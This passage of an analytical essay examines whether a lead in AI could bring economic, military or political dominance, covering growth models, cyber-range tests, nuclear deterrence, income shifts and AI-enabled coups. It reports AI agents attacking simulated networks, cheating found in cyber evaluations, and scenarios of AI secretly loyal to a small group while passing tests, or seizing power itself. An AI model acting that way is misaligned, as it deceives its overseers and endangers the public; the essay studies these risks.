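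So a leader would need a concerted effort to block diffusion, and Davidson doubts that the United States would make one under normal politics. Its companies compete with one another, and many Americans would object to impoverishing friendly democracies. He sees two ways it might happen anyway. A small group could seize power and use obedient AI to control trade. Or the United States and its allies could set out to outgrow authoritarian countries. He considers the second more likely because the United States and its allies already restrict exports of AI chips. A bloc led by China could also set out to outgrow its rivals.

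### Could a smaller country do it?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, took a much stronger view in an online discussion of the essay. He thinks China, or perhaps even Israel, could outgrow everyone else if it had a six-month lead in a very fast intelligence explosion and nobody attacked or blockaded it. Followers would copy too slowly, for the reasons given earlier. In his group's scenario *AI 2027*, when the leader's research runs at 100 times the normal speed, a project six months behind still has AI below the level of the best human researchers.

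Davidson accepted that this could happen to followers with much weaker AI, but he expected the software explosion to level off eventually. Germany would then get equally good AI, and if factories still took years to multiply, it would have time to catch up. Kokotajlo expects the industrial expansion to overlap with the software one. He thinks the leader could already have more than half of the world's useful industrial capacity by the time the followers had comparable AI.

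They also disagreed about who would profit from production abroad. Kokotajlo agreed that much production would take place in other countries, but pointed out that European colonisers also built factories, mines and railways on other people's land. Davidson answered that the German government could tax factories in Germany. He added that a company like ASML could demand a large share of the profits, or wait six months and deal with the second-best AI developer. Kokotajlo thought that a superintelligent AI could get round such a company by hacking it, buying it or hiring away its staff. Davidson doubted that hacking would work, because companies keep key data offline and in people's heads, and thought replacing ASML would take many months.

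Kokotajlo conceded that if Israel had 5 per cent of the world's compute and the United States had more than ten times as much, Israel would probably lose its lead. His example therefore works only if something else keeps the United States six months behind. The larger disagreement is about how quickly robots could build more robots. Nobody has measured this because no factories where robots do so exist.

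### Would a majority turn on itself?

The last objection is that outgrowing the rest of the world would set a dangerous precedent. If 51 of 100 people with equal shares of the economy formed a bloc and left the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could then do the same to the remaining 25, and so on until only two people were left. Anyone who expected this might refuse to join the first bloc.

Davidson gives several reasons why the objection might fail. Members might simply take the risk, as people who stage coups do, or use AI to make promises they couldn't later break. A shared ideology such as democracy could hold the bloc together. If the bloc is a single country, its government can stop half the economy from breaking away. He finds the last two reasons most convincing. The last one holds only if the government stays in control of an economy that no longer needs most people's labour.

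### Unclaimed resources in space

A country could also gain a larger share of the world economy by taking resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. If technology could collect the rest, and raw materials didn't run short, output could grow about a billionfold. Whoever controlled that energy would dominate the world economy.

Davidson leaves open whether a country could take more of the new resources than its share of world output. A country with 60 per cent of world output might get only 60 per cent of the new resources, especially if other countries saw the danger and expanded too. It would get more if arriving first gave it a large advantage, or if it could convince the others that it would respect their sovereignty.

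But even a proportional division could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose superior technology has given the United States 90 per cent of world output. Once technology reaches its limits, the other countries can catch up and the American share falls. If the United States takes 90 per cent of the solar system's resources before they catch up, the others will eventually have equally good technology but far less to use it on.

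It would be hard for the leading country to appropriate outer space without breaking international norms, because the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids it. The leader would need other countries to agree to change the treaty or to be too weak to enforce it.

### Could a single company do it?

Davidson thinks one company outgrowing the rest of the world is unlikely but "strikingly plausible". The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. The first company to automate AI research might get far enough ahead to attract most of the investment and buy most of the world's chips. It might also lobby for favourable rules or sabotage its rivals.

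The company would then have to acquire more than half of the world's physical capital before the monopoly ended. Davidson puts the total at about $400 trillion, far too much to buy. Suppose the company starts with $1 trillion of robots and factories and keeps its monopoly for another nine months. This capital would grow to $512 trillion if it doubled every month, but to less than $1.7 trillion if it doubled once a year.

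Davidson estimates a doubling time of about a year just after AGI, which is much too slow for the company to succeed. He later decided to count from the end of the software explosion instead, when the company would have far better AI and would have had longer to experiment with robots. That made success more plausible to him, though he still thought the company would probably fail.

It is easier for a company than for a country to refuse sales that would help its rivals. Kokotajlo suggested that a company could sell software, films and medicines to the rest of the world, spend the money on raw materials and labour, and keep its best industrial technology for itself. But it would be operating on the territory of a government with strong security reasons to intervene.

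### Would growth explode at all?

Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much. His earlier report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), argues that it could, and defines explosive growth as more than 30 per cent a year for the world economy. World growth first exceeded 0.03 per cent a year around 5000 BC, 0.3 per cent around 1400 and 3 per cent shortly after 1900. For most of that time, growth fed on itself, because higher output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. This feedback loop broke from about 1880, when people in richer countries began having fewer children, and growth in output per person in the leading economies settled at about 2 per cent a year. AI could restore the loop if higher output were used to create more AI workers, who would produce more ideas.

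In the most comprehensive expert survey that Davidson found, every respondent thought growth per person would probably average less than 5 per cent a year until 2100. However, the survey had no questions about explosive growth and didn't mention advanced AI as a possible cause.

Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University (not the Jones of Jones and Tonetti), reviewed the 2021 report and thought 30 per cent growth very unlikely. He objected that the tenfold jumps depend on unreliable figures for ancient growth. The reliable figures show growth rising by about three percentage points. At 30 per cent a year, people would be about 700 times richer after 25 years, and they would have to replace most of their buildings, machines and skills along the way. Many owners and workers would try to prevent that.

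His main argument was about bottlenecks. As some goods become cheap, people spend more of their money on whatever remains hard to produce. In 2018 one farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours, yet agriculture now makes up only a couple of per cent of the American economy because food became cheap. Self-driving cars would replace drivers, but building more of them wouldn't get anyone across town faster.

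Jones calculated that output per person would rise by only 50 per cent if AI did half of all tasks infinitely well. Davidson's own calculation gave a fourfold rise. Jones and Tonetti have a formula that shows how much the answer depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks:

| Elasticity | Output if AI does a third of the economy infinitely well | Output if AI does half of it infinitely well |
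|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 2 times |
| 0.75 | 3.4 times | 8 times |

If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3, meaning that one task is a poor substitute for another, infinitely good AI without robots would raise output by less than 20 per cent, because pay for mental work makes up roughly a third of the economy. Even if machines did 95 per cent of tasks infinitely well, output would rise only about 3.6-fold. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people got better at the remaining 5 per cent.

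Davidson's argument depends on machines taking over those tasks too. If they never do, a follower that automates as much as the leader will reach the same ceiling on output per worker, and the countries with the most workers will have the largest economies. It may be hard to tell in advance whether machines will take over every task. When Jones and Tonetti assume that automation continues at its historical pace, growth looks almost the same for the next 75 years whether machines eventually do all tasks or only 97 per cent of them.

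Research has bottlenecks of its own. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, calculates how much faster a field could progress if AI were infinitely good at the tasks it did. He assumes that machines account for a third of research spending at the start and that slow tasks hold back fast ones as strongly as they do in Amdahl's law:

| Share of researchers' tasks that AI takes over | Maximum initial speed-up |
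|---|---|
| None (only existing machine tasks improve) | 2.25 times |
| 25 per cent | 4 times |
| 50 per cent | 9 times |
| 90 per cent | 225 times |

An earlier study of hundreds of fields found bottlenecks of about this strength, though it compared teams of people rather than machines. The limits are much looser in software, where nearly every task is mental, than in drug development, where experiments take time. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives an extrapolation in which AI progress becomes ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation, if no new bottleneck appears. Even that speed-up might not reach farms, building sites and hospitals for years.

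Newer models give some support to both sides. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, simulate an economy that fully automates software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. In the simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years, because research in each sector helps the others and higher output pays for more research. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough, but Benjamin Jones doubts that it will. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* questions the assumption that every doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion. Research is hard to divide among more and more workers, so the usual evidence for an explosion is weaker than it looks, although the article still describes one as probable.

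In their review of this literature, Trammell and Korinek find that growth would rise dramatically if machines took over all production and could build copies of themselves. Automating research alone might not be enough for this. A country that leads in AI research but lacks capable robots may therefore never reach the accelerating growth that Davidson describes.

A country could also gain power without much GDP growth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes the expansion of factories, buildings and infrastructure from growth in GDP. A country's industry could expand enormously while its GDP rose much less, because the goods it produced in abundance became cheap. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D* argues that automating research on AI, chips, cyber operations and weapons could add more to national power than using AI throughout the economy, even if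 it added less to growth.

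## How could an AI lead become military dominance?

A country has a *decisive strategic advantage* (DSA), in Bostrom's sense, if it is superior enough to dominate the world, even if it never does. Whether it has one depends on its rivals' strength as well as its own. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that could have let a country conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. A country that can destroy its rivals' cities doesn't have a DSA if those rivals can also destroy its cities.

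Better AI, stronger armed forces and the ability to compel a rival are different things, though arguments about AI races often conflate them. A country may have the best AI but an army that hardly uses it, or a far stronger army but no way to make its opponent obey. Mateusz, a writer at Convergence Analysis, gives the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq as examples of the second case. In 2016 the United States spent more than seven times as much on defence research as all other OECD countries combined, according to Pruet and colleagues, but the Taliban retook Kabul in 2021.

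These wars are imperfect evidence against a DSA. In Iraq, American forces defeated the army and removed the government within weeks, and struggled only afterwards to establish the order they wanted. The United States also did not use nuclear weapons in any of the three. The examples show how hard it is to control a country while keeping losses and destruction to a level the stronger side will accept, and a more ruthless government might accept more. An advantage short of a DSA can still matter a lot, for instance if the leader would win any war but lose many people and cities.

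### What software can speed up

AI would speed up some weapons research much more than the rest. Breaking a code is mostly mathematics, so whoever leads in AI could do the work in a data centre and start reading messages as soon as the code was broken. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that research that needs slow or expensive experiments would gain less.

Detecting submarines requires both kinds of work. Three NATO countries and Russia keep nuclear missiles on submarines because an enemy can't easily find them. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold. The field would then make a century's progress in ten years, before the last of the United States' twelve planned Columbia-class submarines was first deployed. One possible route is a superconductor that works at higher temperatures, which would make very sensitive magnetic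 detectors more practical. AI is helping researchers look for one, but nobody has confirmed a breakthrough. Even with the right material, a navy would have to manufacture the detectors, spread them across an ocean and learn to tell submarines from wrecks.

In intelligence work, AI can analyze far more intercepted messages and satellite images than human analysts can. It might also infer secrets from public information, such as a military unit's destination from patterns in its earlier movements. But it still needs satellites and sensors to collect the information, and the other side can conceal its activity or plant false clues. An army that wants to destroy a mobile missile launcher also needs a weapon close enough to hit it before it moves.

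Better planning could produce sudden jumps in advantage. Suppose a retreat looks like an opportunity for the enemy until the sixth move, when it leads to an ambush. An enemy that plans four moves ahead will advance, but one that plans eight moves ahead won't. Pruet and colleagues argue that a side with deeper planning could therefore set traps that the other side can't see. But planning in a war also depends on good predictions. If each prediction has a 90 per cent chance of being right, the chance that eight in a row are all right is only 43 per cent.

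Commanders and politicians would still have to decide whether to act on the plan. If the 1962 Cuban missile crisis had moved ten times as fast, it would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought that having only 24 hours to decide would have led to a much riskier choice. A government could let AI decide instead, but then it would have to trust the AI with a decision about war.

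Mass production depends least on software. AI can design a drone and plan the factory, but someone must still build the factory and supply it with motors, batteries and explosives. The United States already had a large car industry in 1940, but it still took four years to raise annual production of military aircraft from about 6,000 to 96,000. Robots that build more robots could make this kind of expansion much faster, but the leader would need them before its AI lead ran out.

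### What the cyber tests measure

Cyber operations need few factories, and testers can measure an AI's skill at them by letting it attack a simulated network. AISI built two such networks, which it calls cyber ranges. "The Last Ones" imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The AI starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to take it over fully, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

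AI has improved quickly at these attacks. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares models given 10 million tokens each. GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed 1.7 of the 32 steps on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. Opus 4.6 reached 16 with 100 million tokens, which AISI estimates cost roughly $85 per attempt.

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version succeeded in six of ten. That version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the rise from three successes to six could be chance, but the improvement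 since 2024 is far too large to be chance.

These networks were much easier to attack than a well-defended one because no defenders were watching for intruders, the AI faced no penalty for setting off an alarm, and the designers had made sure that a route to full control existed. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone has given it access, but can't say whether it could attack well-defended ones. The scores may also warrant some caution, because in July AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability.

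A test on real software gives a better idea of what AI can do without a planned route. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a study the security company Irregular carried out with OpenAI, covers 226 challenges on current software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found several previously unknown security flaws. It solved none of the hardest challenges and didn't succeed against fully hardened targets. In separate tasks on avoiding detection, it succeeded 52 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Poor stealth would matter more in a military operation, where an attacker may have to stay hidden in a network for months before using its access.

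To disable a rival's armed forces with a cyber attack, a leader would have to break into many well-guarded systems, some of them not connected to the internet, and make them all fail at the right moment. Soldiers could still fight without some of their computers, and engineers would start repairing them. A cyber attack could be very useful at the start of a war, but the leader would need other weapons to exploit the confusion.

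The advantage may also be brief. Moonshot released Kimi K3 a little over three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 took over The Last Ones, a simulated network, in one of ten attempts. It was still far behind the best American models, completing an average of 17 steps of the attack compared with their 28.5.

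### Could a leader disarm a nuclear rival?

Some people who expect dominance think AI could defeat even nuclear deterrence. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee quoted by Amadori and colleagues, expects better sensors to find hidden missiles and robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for each missile. The leader could then destroy most of its rival's nuclear weapons on the ground or at sea and shoot down the rest.

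Both steps would have to work almost perfectly. Suppose the rival has 300 warheads:

| Destroyed before launch | Shot down after launch | Warheads that arrive on average | Chance that at least one arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 90 per cent | 3 | 95 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 90 per cent | 0.3 | 26 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 99 per cent | 0.03 | 3 per cent |

The table assumes that each warhead survives or fails independently of the others. In practice, one failure could let many through at once, for instance if the leader missed a submarine or a new decoy fooled every interceptor. The rival could also build more warheads while the leader was building its defences, or strike before those defences were ready.

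The leader couldn't fully test such an attack before trying it. The American navy entered the Second World War with a torpedo that it had hardly tested with live warheads. The torpedo ran too deep and often failed to explode, and the navy took almost two years to fix it. AI could simulate many more situations than the navy's engineers could, but a simulation contains only the defences its makers know about. So a leader might not dare to use even an excellent system.

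Uncertainty can also help the leader, because a rival that doubts that its missiles would work might give in to a threat. But the leader would still risk losing a city. Unless it could convince others that it would take that risk, even a very good defence might win it concessions but not control.

### Would gradual progress be enough?

Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that one project could gain a DSA without suddenly leaping ahead, contrary to what many people think. He assumed that AI would change the world gradually, like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and still gave at least a 30 per cent chance that one AI project would become able to take over the world.

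Kokotajlo first compared military power across time using Elo ratings, which rank chess players. A player rated 400 points above another wins about 90 per cent of the time. He thought that Germany in 1939 would have been about 400 points stronger than the entire world of 1910, and that several other countries in the past 300 years could have conquered the world of 30 years before. Warships from 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. If technology moves 10 times faster, a three-year lead should be worth as much as a 30-year lead was then. If it moves 100 times faster, a lead of about four months should be enough.

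Kokotajlo explained how a project could get that far ahead without making more discoveries than everyone else combined. Suppose the world publishes 90 new ideas a year, while the leading project makes 12 discoveries and the second project makes 10, and both keep theirs secret. The leader then has 102 new ideas and the second project has 100. The other projects together find far more than the leader, but none of them has as many ideas to use. If ideas also speed up research, the gap grows faster. He expected leaks and spying to increase only a little, because people and their institutions would remain much the same.

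A few months later he found a serious flaw in the argument. Suppose the leader has 30 secret ideas and its rival gains 10 ideas a year, so the rival needs three years to catch up. If all research then becomes ten times as fast, the rival gains 100 ideas a year and catches up in less than four months. To keep a three-year lead, the leader would have to build up 300 secret ideas. It can't do that if most of its progress comes from public research, which the rival can use too. He concluded that keeping a three-year lead through the acceleration would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

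The argument is stronger if the leader does much of the important research itself and publishes little of it. Automated AI research could make this possible, since the leader's own AI would be making the discoveries. Kokotajlo later suggested that a single company might gain a DSA if it did about 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start. Nobody knows whether that share is high enough, or how to measure it across fields as different as chip design and submarine detection.

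His historical comparison has another weakness. Germany in 1939 had thousands of aircraft and tanks, factories to replace them and crews who knew how to use them, as well as 30 extra years of ideas. If AI did 30 years of research in four months, the leader would have the designs but hardly any of the equipment.

Armies also take time to learn how to use new equipment. In 1940 France and its allies had more tanks than Germany, and many French tanks had thicker armour. Germany concentrated its tanks, gave them radios and trained their crews to work with aircraft, and it defeated France in six weeks. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, thinks AI's military impact will depend mainly on how well armed forces absorb it. A country with slightly older AI could therefore end up with the stronger army if it adopts that AI quickly. The military also needs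 access to computing power, and a country whose chips belong to many companies may need months to redirect them in an emergency.

Other countries could combine against the leader, as they did against Germany. Kokotajlo replied that AI research would be harder to share than trade, because it depends on a few talented people talking to one another. He added that a successful coalition would itself be a project that could gain a decisive strategic advantage. But allies can counter a stronger country without sharing research. They can refuse it raw materials, offer one another bases or promise to retaliate with their nuclear weapons if it attacks a member. Sharing may also get easier if AI does the research, since one ally can send another a copy of its model's weights.

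### The American nuclear monopoly

From July 1945 to August 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. Few countries have ever had such a large lead in such an important weapon, so the period is a useful test of how much control a lead can bring.

The atomic bomb helped end the war with Japan, though historians disagree about how much it mattered compared with the Soviet declaration of war. It also let the United States send most of its soldiers home while promising to defend Western Europe against a much larger Soviet army. Stalin never attacked Western Europe, but nobody knows whether he would have without the American bomb.

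The United States had much less success when it tried to change what the Soviet Union was already doing. In 1946 it proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union refused. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin that June. President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain, but they were not equipped to carry atomic bombs. He broke the blockade by flying in food and coal for almost a year.

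One reason for these failures is that the United States had very few bombs and few aircraft that could carry them. It had nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 a year later and 50 in mid-1948. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The committee expected the attack to kill up to 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry, but not to make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from advancing into Western Europe. The Soviet Union had lost about 27 million people in the war against Germany and had kept fighting.

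The monopoly also ended sooner than American intelligence analysts expected, as they thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953. As Kokotajlo notes, the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb, and still needed four more years to build its own. Secrecy and the difficulty of making bomb material delayed the Soviet Union, but the United States didn't know how long the delay would last.

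A longer monopoly might have turned out differently. By 1955 the United States had more than 2,000 nuclear weapons, some far more powerful than the bombs of 1945. If the Soviet Union had still had none, an American government willing to kill tens of millions of people could probably have forced it to surrender. The United States also chose not to start a preventive war during its monopoly, so we can't tell from those years everything a more aggressive government could have achieved.

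AI might give a leader advantages that the atomic bomb did not. A leader's AI could improve itself and help with many kinds of weapon at once. A company can also copy a finished model within hours, whereas each bomb needed plutonium or uranium that took months to make. But the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with in 1945. Russia and China have them now, and a leader in AI would have to overcome those weapons to become dominant.

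## Who would gain and who would lose, within and between countries?

A country could come to dominate the world economy while many of its own citizens got poorer. Sytsma's and Davidson's models can't show this because they treat each country or bloc as a single actor. In practice, a lead in AI would affect at least four groups differently:

- **The leading company's owners and managers.** Owners gain if profits rise. Managers also decide what the AI does and who may use it, even if they own few shares.
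- **Its government.** It can tax the company, use its AI for defence and spying, and restrict its exports.
- **Workers and other firms in the same country.** They can buy better AI, but some of them also have to compete with it.
- **People in other countries.** They can use the AI if the company sells it to them, but they have no vote on the rules it follows.

These groups can want opposite things even when all of them expect to benefit. An export ban might strengthen the government's position but reduce shareholders' returns by closing off a large market. Cheap AI helps other firms but reduces the leading company's profit.

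### How income moves from workers to owners

National income goes partly to labour, mostly as wages, and partly to capital, as profits, rent and interest. According to Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), capital's share in developed countries has historically been between 20 and 40 per cent. They use hammers to explain why this share has not risen indefinitely. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as hammers multiply, each one earns its owner less and workers become more valuable. A robot that swings its own hammer doesn't need a worker, so it stays useful however many robots there are.

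The elasticity of substitution, which earlier measured how easily AI can take the place of people, can also be applied to capital as a whole. If capital starts with a third of income and the elasticity stays constant, the standard formula gives these shares:

| Capital per worker | Capital's share, elasticity of 0.5 | Capital's share, elasticity of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 33 per cent | 33 per cent |
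| 4 times as much | 11 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 100 times as much | 0.5 per cent | 83 per cent |

As Albrecht points out in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, most estimates put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour well below 1. Trammell and Patel agree about the past, citing a review of 2,419 estimates, but think AI and robots will eventually push the elasticity above 1. Past estimates can't show whether that will happen, because they come from economies in which no machine could do most human work. But they do suggest that as long as people remain essential for some tasks, capital's share may not rise much and labour's share could even increase.

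Wages can also rise while labour's share of output falls. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) presents a model in which a 10 per cent increase in AI capital raises wages by about 0.35 per cent and output by 1.38 per cent. Labour's share falls from 53 to about 52.5 per cent because owners of capital gain more than workers.

Full automation would be much worse for people who live on wages. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) predicts that labour's share of income will fall steeply once machines do every job better than people, and that this would increase inequality because ownership of capital is less evenly spread than the ability to work.

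American figures illustrate how uneven that ownership is. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put the American coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for shares in listed companies. In 2022, 42 per cent of Americans owned no shares. The poorest half of Americans hold about half their wealth in property, usually their own homes, which contribute nothing to making chips or robots.

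Private companies now hold 19 per cent of American corporate capital, up from 8 per cent in 2000, and most savers can't invest in them directly. Large AI companies may eventually sell shares to the public, as Anthropic was preparing to do, and pension funds could then buy some. By then, the founders, early staff and private investors will already have received much of the gain from the companies' growth.

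### What competition among AI suppliers changes

Suppose an insurer pays a clerk $50,000 a year to process claims, and an AI that does the job equally well costs $5,000 a year to run. Replacing the clerk saves $45,000 a year, and the price of the AI determines who keeps that money.

A single supplier could charge $49,000, just low enough to make the insurer switch. If a rival had an older AI that cost $20,000 to run, the leader couldn't charge more than about $20,000. Several suppliers with equally good AI would undercut one another until the price fell close to $5,000.

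| | Price of the AI | Leading supplier's profit | Insurer's saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier | $49,000 | $44,000 | $1,000 |
| A leader and a follower with older AI | $20,000 | $15,000 | $30,000 |
| Several equal suppliers | $5,000 | None | $45,000 |

If insurers also compete with one another, they have to cut premiums, and most of the saving goes to customers. The clerk gains only as a customer. To keep the job, the clerk would have to work for less than the price of the AI, which is about $49,000 if one company supplies it but only $5,000 if several do. Competition spreads the gains more widely but does more harm to the people AI replaces.

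The leader's $15,000 profit in the middle row is the difference between its costs and the follower's. A recursive lead could widen that difference, but the profit would disappear if the follower caught up.

Competition may not last, because at a price of $5,000 no supplier earns back what it spent on developing the AI. Some would merge or give up, and the rest could then raise their prices. If a chip shortage pushed the cost of running the AI up to $30,000, the insurer would save only $20,000, even with fierce competition between suppliers. The other $25,000 would go to whoever made or owned the chips.

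*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) extends this reasoning to a whole economy with three kinds of worker. AI can replace some of them, such as translators and customer service staff, and their wages fall because employers can buy AI instead. Wages rise in line with GDP for nurses, managers and others whom AI helps but can't replace. Engineers and researchers who build AI do best, since other firms have to compete with AI companies to hire them. If their pay makes up half the cost of producing AI, the model's equations imply that doubling AI's productivity quadruples their wages relative to those of workers AI replaces.

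In the model, a monopoly makes both effects smaller because it sells less AI at a higher price. It hires fewer engineers and displaces fewer clerks, but the whole economy produces less.

Jackson and Kanik's model explains inequality among workers better than it explains the shift of income from labour to capital. In it, labour alone produces AI, so under competition all income goes to workers and none to owners. The model also assumes that AI can't replace the engineers who build it, which a recursive lead might change. If AI took over most AI research, these engineers, who gain the most in the model, could become easy to replace, and their company's owners would keep what it used to pay them.

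### What the data show so far

A few companies are spending heavily on AI. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon plan capital spending of $725 billion in 2026, 77 per cent more than in 2025, though some of it pays for things other than AI (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). AI developers' revenue is much smaller but growing quickly. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached over $20 billion in 2025, up from $6 billion a year earlier (Sherwood News, *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025*, 2026). In August 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion, citing a single unnamed source (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*).

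These investors may still lose money. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) notes that their investments will pay off only if AI companies eventually bring in trillions. Many people who invested in British railways in the 1840s lost their savings, though passengers could still use the railways. High spending and revenue show that money is concentrated in a few companies today, but they aren't evidence of a recursive lead, since a company can sell a lot of AI without its AI doing much research.

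Ownership of compute has also moved to companies. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that companies' share of the computing power in its dataset rose from about 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025. Governments and universities had most of the rest. The dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputers, so the exact shares are uncertain. Compute is more relevant than revenue to a recursive lead because automated research needs a lot of it, though a company could instead use all its chips to serve customers.

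The evidence on jobs is mixed. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used payroll records and found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent since late 2022, relative to less exposed occupations. In an August 2026 update, they put the gap at 19 per cent but found no widespread displacement of workers. Other causes, such as higher interest rates or the end of the pandemic hiring boom in technology, could explain part of the gap.

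In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) followed 25,000 workers in Denmark in 11 occupations exposed to AI. They found no significant effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours, and ruled out average effects larger than 1 per cent. The two results are compatible, because the Danish study covers workers of all ages and ends in 2024. Companies may also react to AI by hiring fewer beginners before they cut anyone's pay.

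A drop in hiring doesn't show where the money goes. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) lists several ways a company can use higher productivity, such as raising pay, shortening hours, expanding, or cutting staff and keeping the surplus. FII Institute's *AI-Led Growth and Jobs in the Emerging and Developing Economies* (2026) reports early signs, especially in the United States, that AI is shifting income from workers of all skill levels to owners of capital. Fewer jobs for young people would fit that view, but would also fit a shift towards older workers. Neither shift would be evidence of a recursive lead, since both could happen even if every company had equally good AI.

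### Ruling without people's cooperation

Workers have political power partly because governments need them. In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet leadership tried to seize power, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building and the coup collapsed within three days.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI could remove this obstacle. Suppose a plot fails if anyone it depends on refuses to take part, and each person is 99 per cent likely to obey. If the plot needs 1,000 people, the chance that all of them obey is about 1 in 23,000. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only 20 people, the chance is 82 per cent. Real coups can survive some refusals, but plotters who need fewer people have fewer to persuade and fewer who might betray them.

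A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeys only him. In the interview *Tom Davidson*, Gultasli quotes Davidson as saying that people in a chain of command can refuse an illegal order and officials can slow down one they consider doubtful. AI built for "complete obedience" would not refuse or delay such orders.

The danger could also come from the company. Its chief executive, or a few engineers, might train an AI to be secretly loyal to them but behave normally in tests. The government might then use that AI in the army or the civil service without knowing about the loyalty. Automated research makes this more worrying, because the AI could build the same loyalty into its successors, and few people would be checking its work.

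A small group might also have sole access to the most capable AI. If a company kept its best systems in house, Davidson told Gultasli, only a few hundred or a few thousand people might control them. That group could use them to plan a coup, hack into military systems or design new weapons, and nobody outside it would have AI good enough to stop them. This is the most direct link between a recursive lead and a coup, since the risk grows as the leader's AI gets further ahead of everyone else's.

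Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think an elected leader could use AI to watch opponents, manipulate public debate and replace independent officials until elections no longer mattered, without anything that looked like a traditional coup.

Governments may replace soldiers with AI for ordinary reasons, such as cost or fear of falling behind another country. This weakens the objection that armies still consist mostly of people, who would have to agree to their own replacement. A loyal force in the capital may also be enough for a coup if the rest of the army hesitates.

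AI could also make coups harder. Developers already train their models to refuse some requests, and an AI that reliably refused illegal orders couldn't be bribed or threatened. Opposition parties, courts and rival companies would have AI too and could use it to uncover a plot. Both protections depend on earlier decisions about how to train the AI and who gets access to it.

Plotters would also need to trust their AI. One participant in the online discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups* argued that anyone who used AI to seize power would make it very easy for the AI to take power itself, because few people would be left to control it. That risk might deter careful plotters, but it would not protect the public if someone ignored it and tried anyway.

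Nobody has staged such a coup, so the argument relies on reasoning and the history of ordinary coups. It explains well why cooperation matters, but we can't use it to estimate how likely an attempt is.

### Would poorer countries catch up or fall behind?

Countries such as South Korea and China became richer by combining cheap labour with imported machines and methods. Trammell and Patel expect this to stop working if machines can do all the work. Countries' incomes per person would then remain roughly proportional to the capital they started with.

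Many poor countries aren't catching up now, so they have less catch-up growth to lose. *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) cites World Bank figures showing that income per person grew by 1.9 per cent a year in the United States between 2016 and 2024, while it fell by 0.3 per cent a year in sub-Saharan Africa. But these countries would still lose the chance to follow China's path later.

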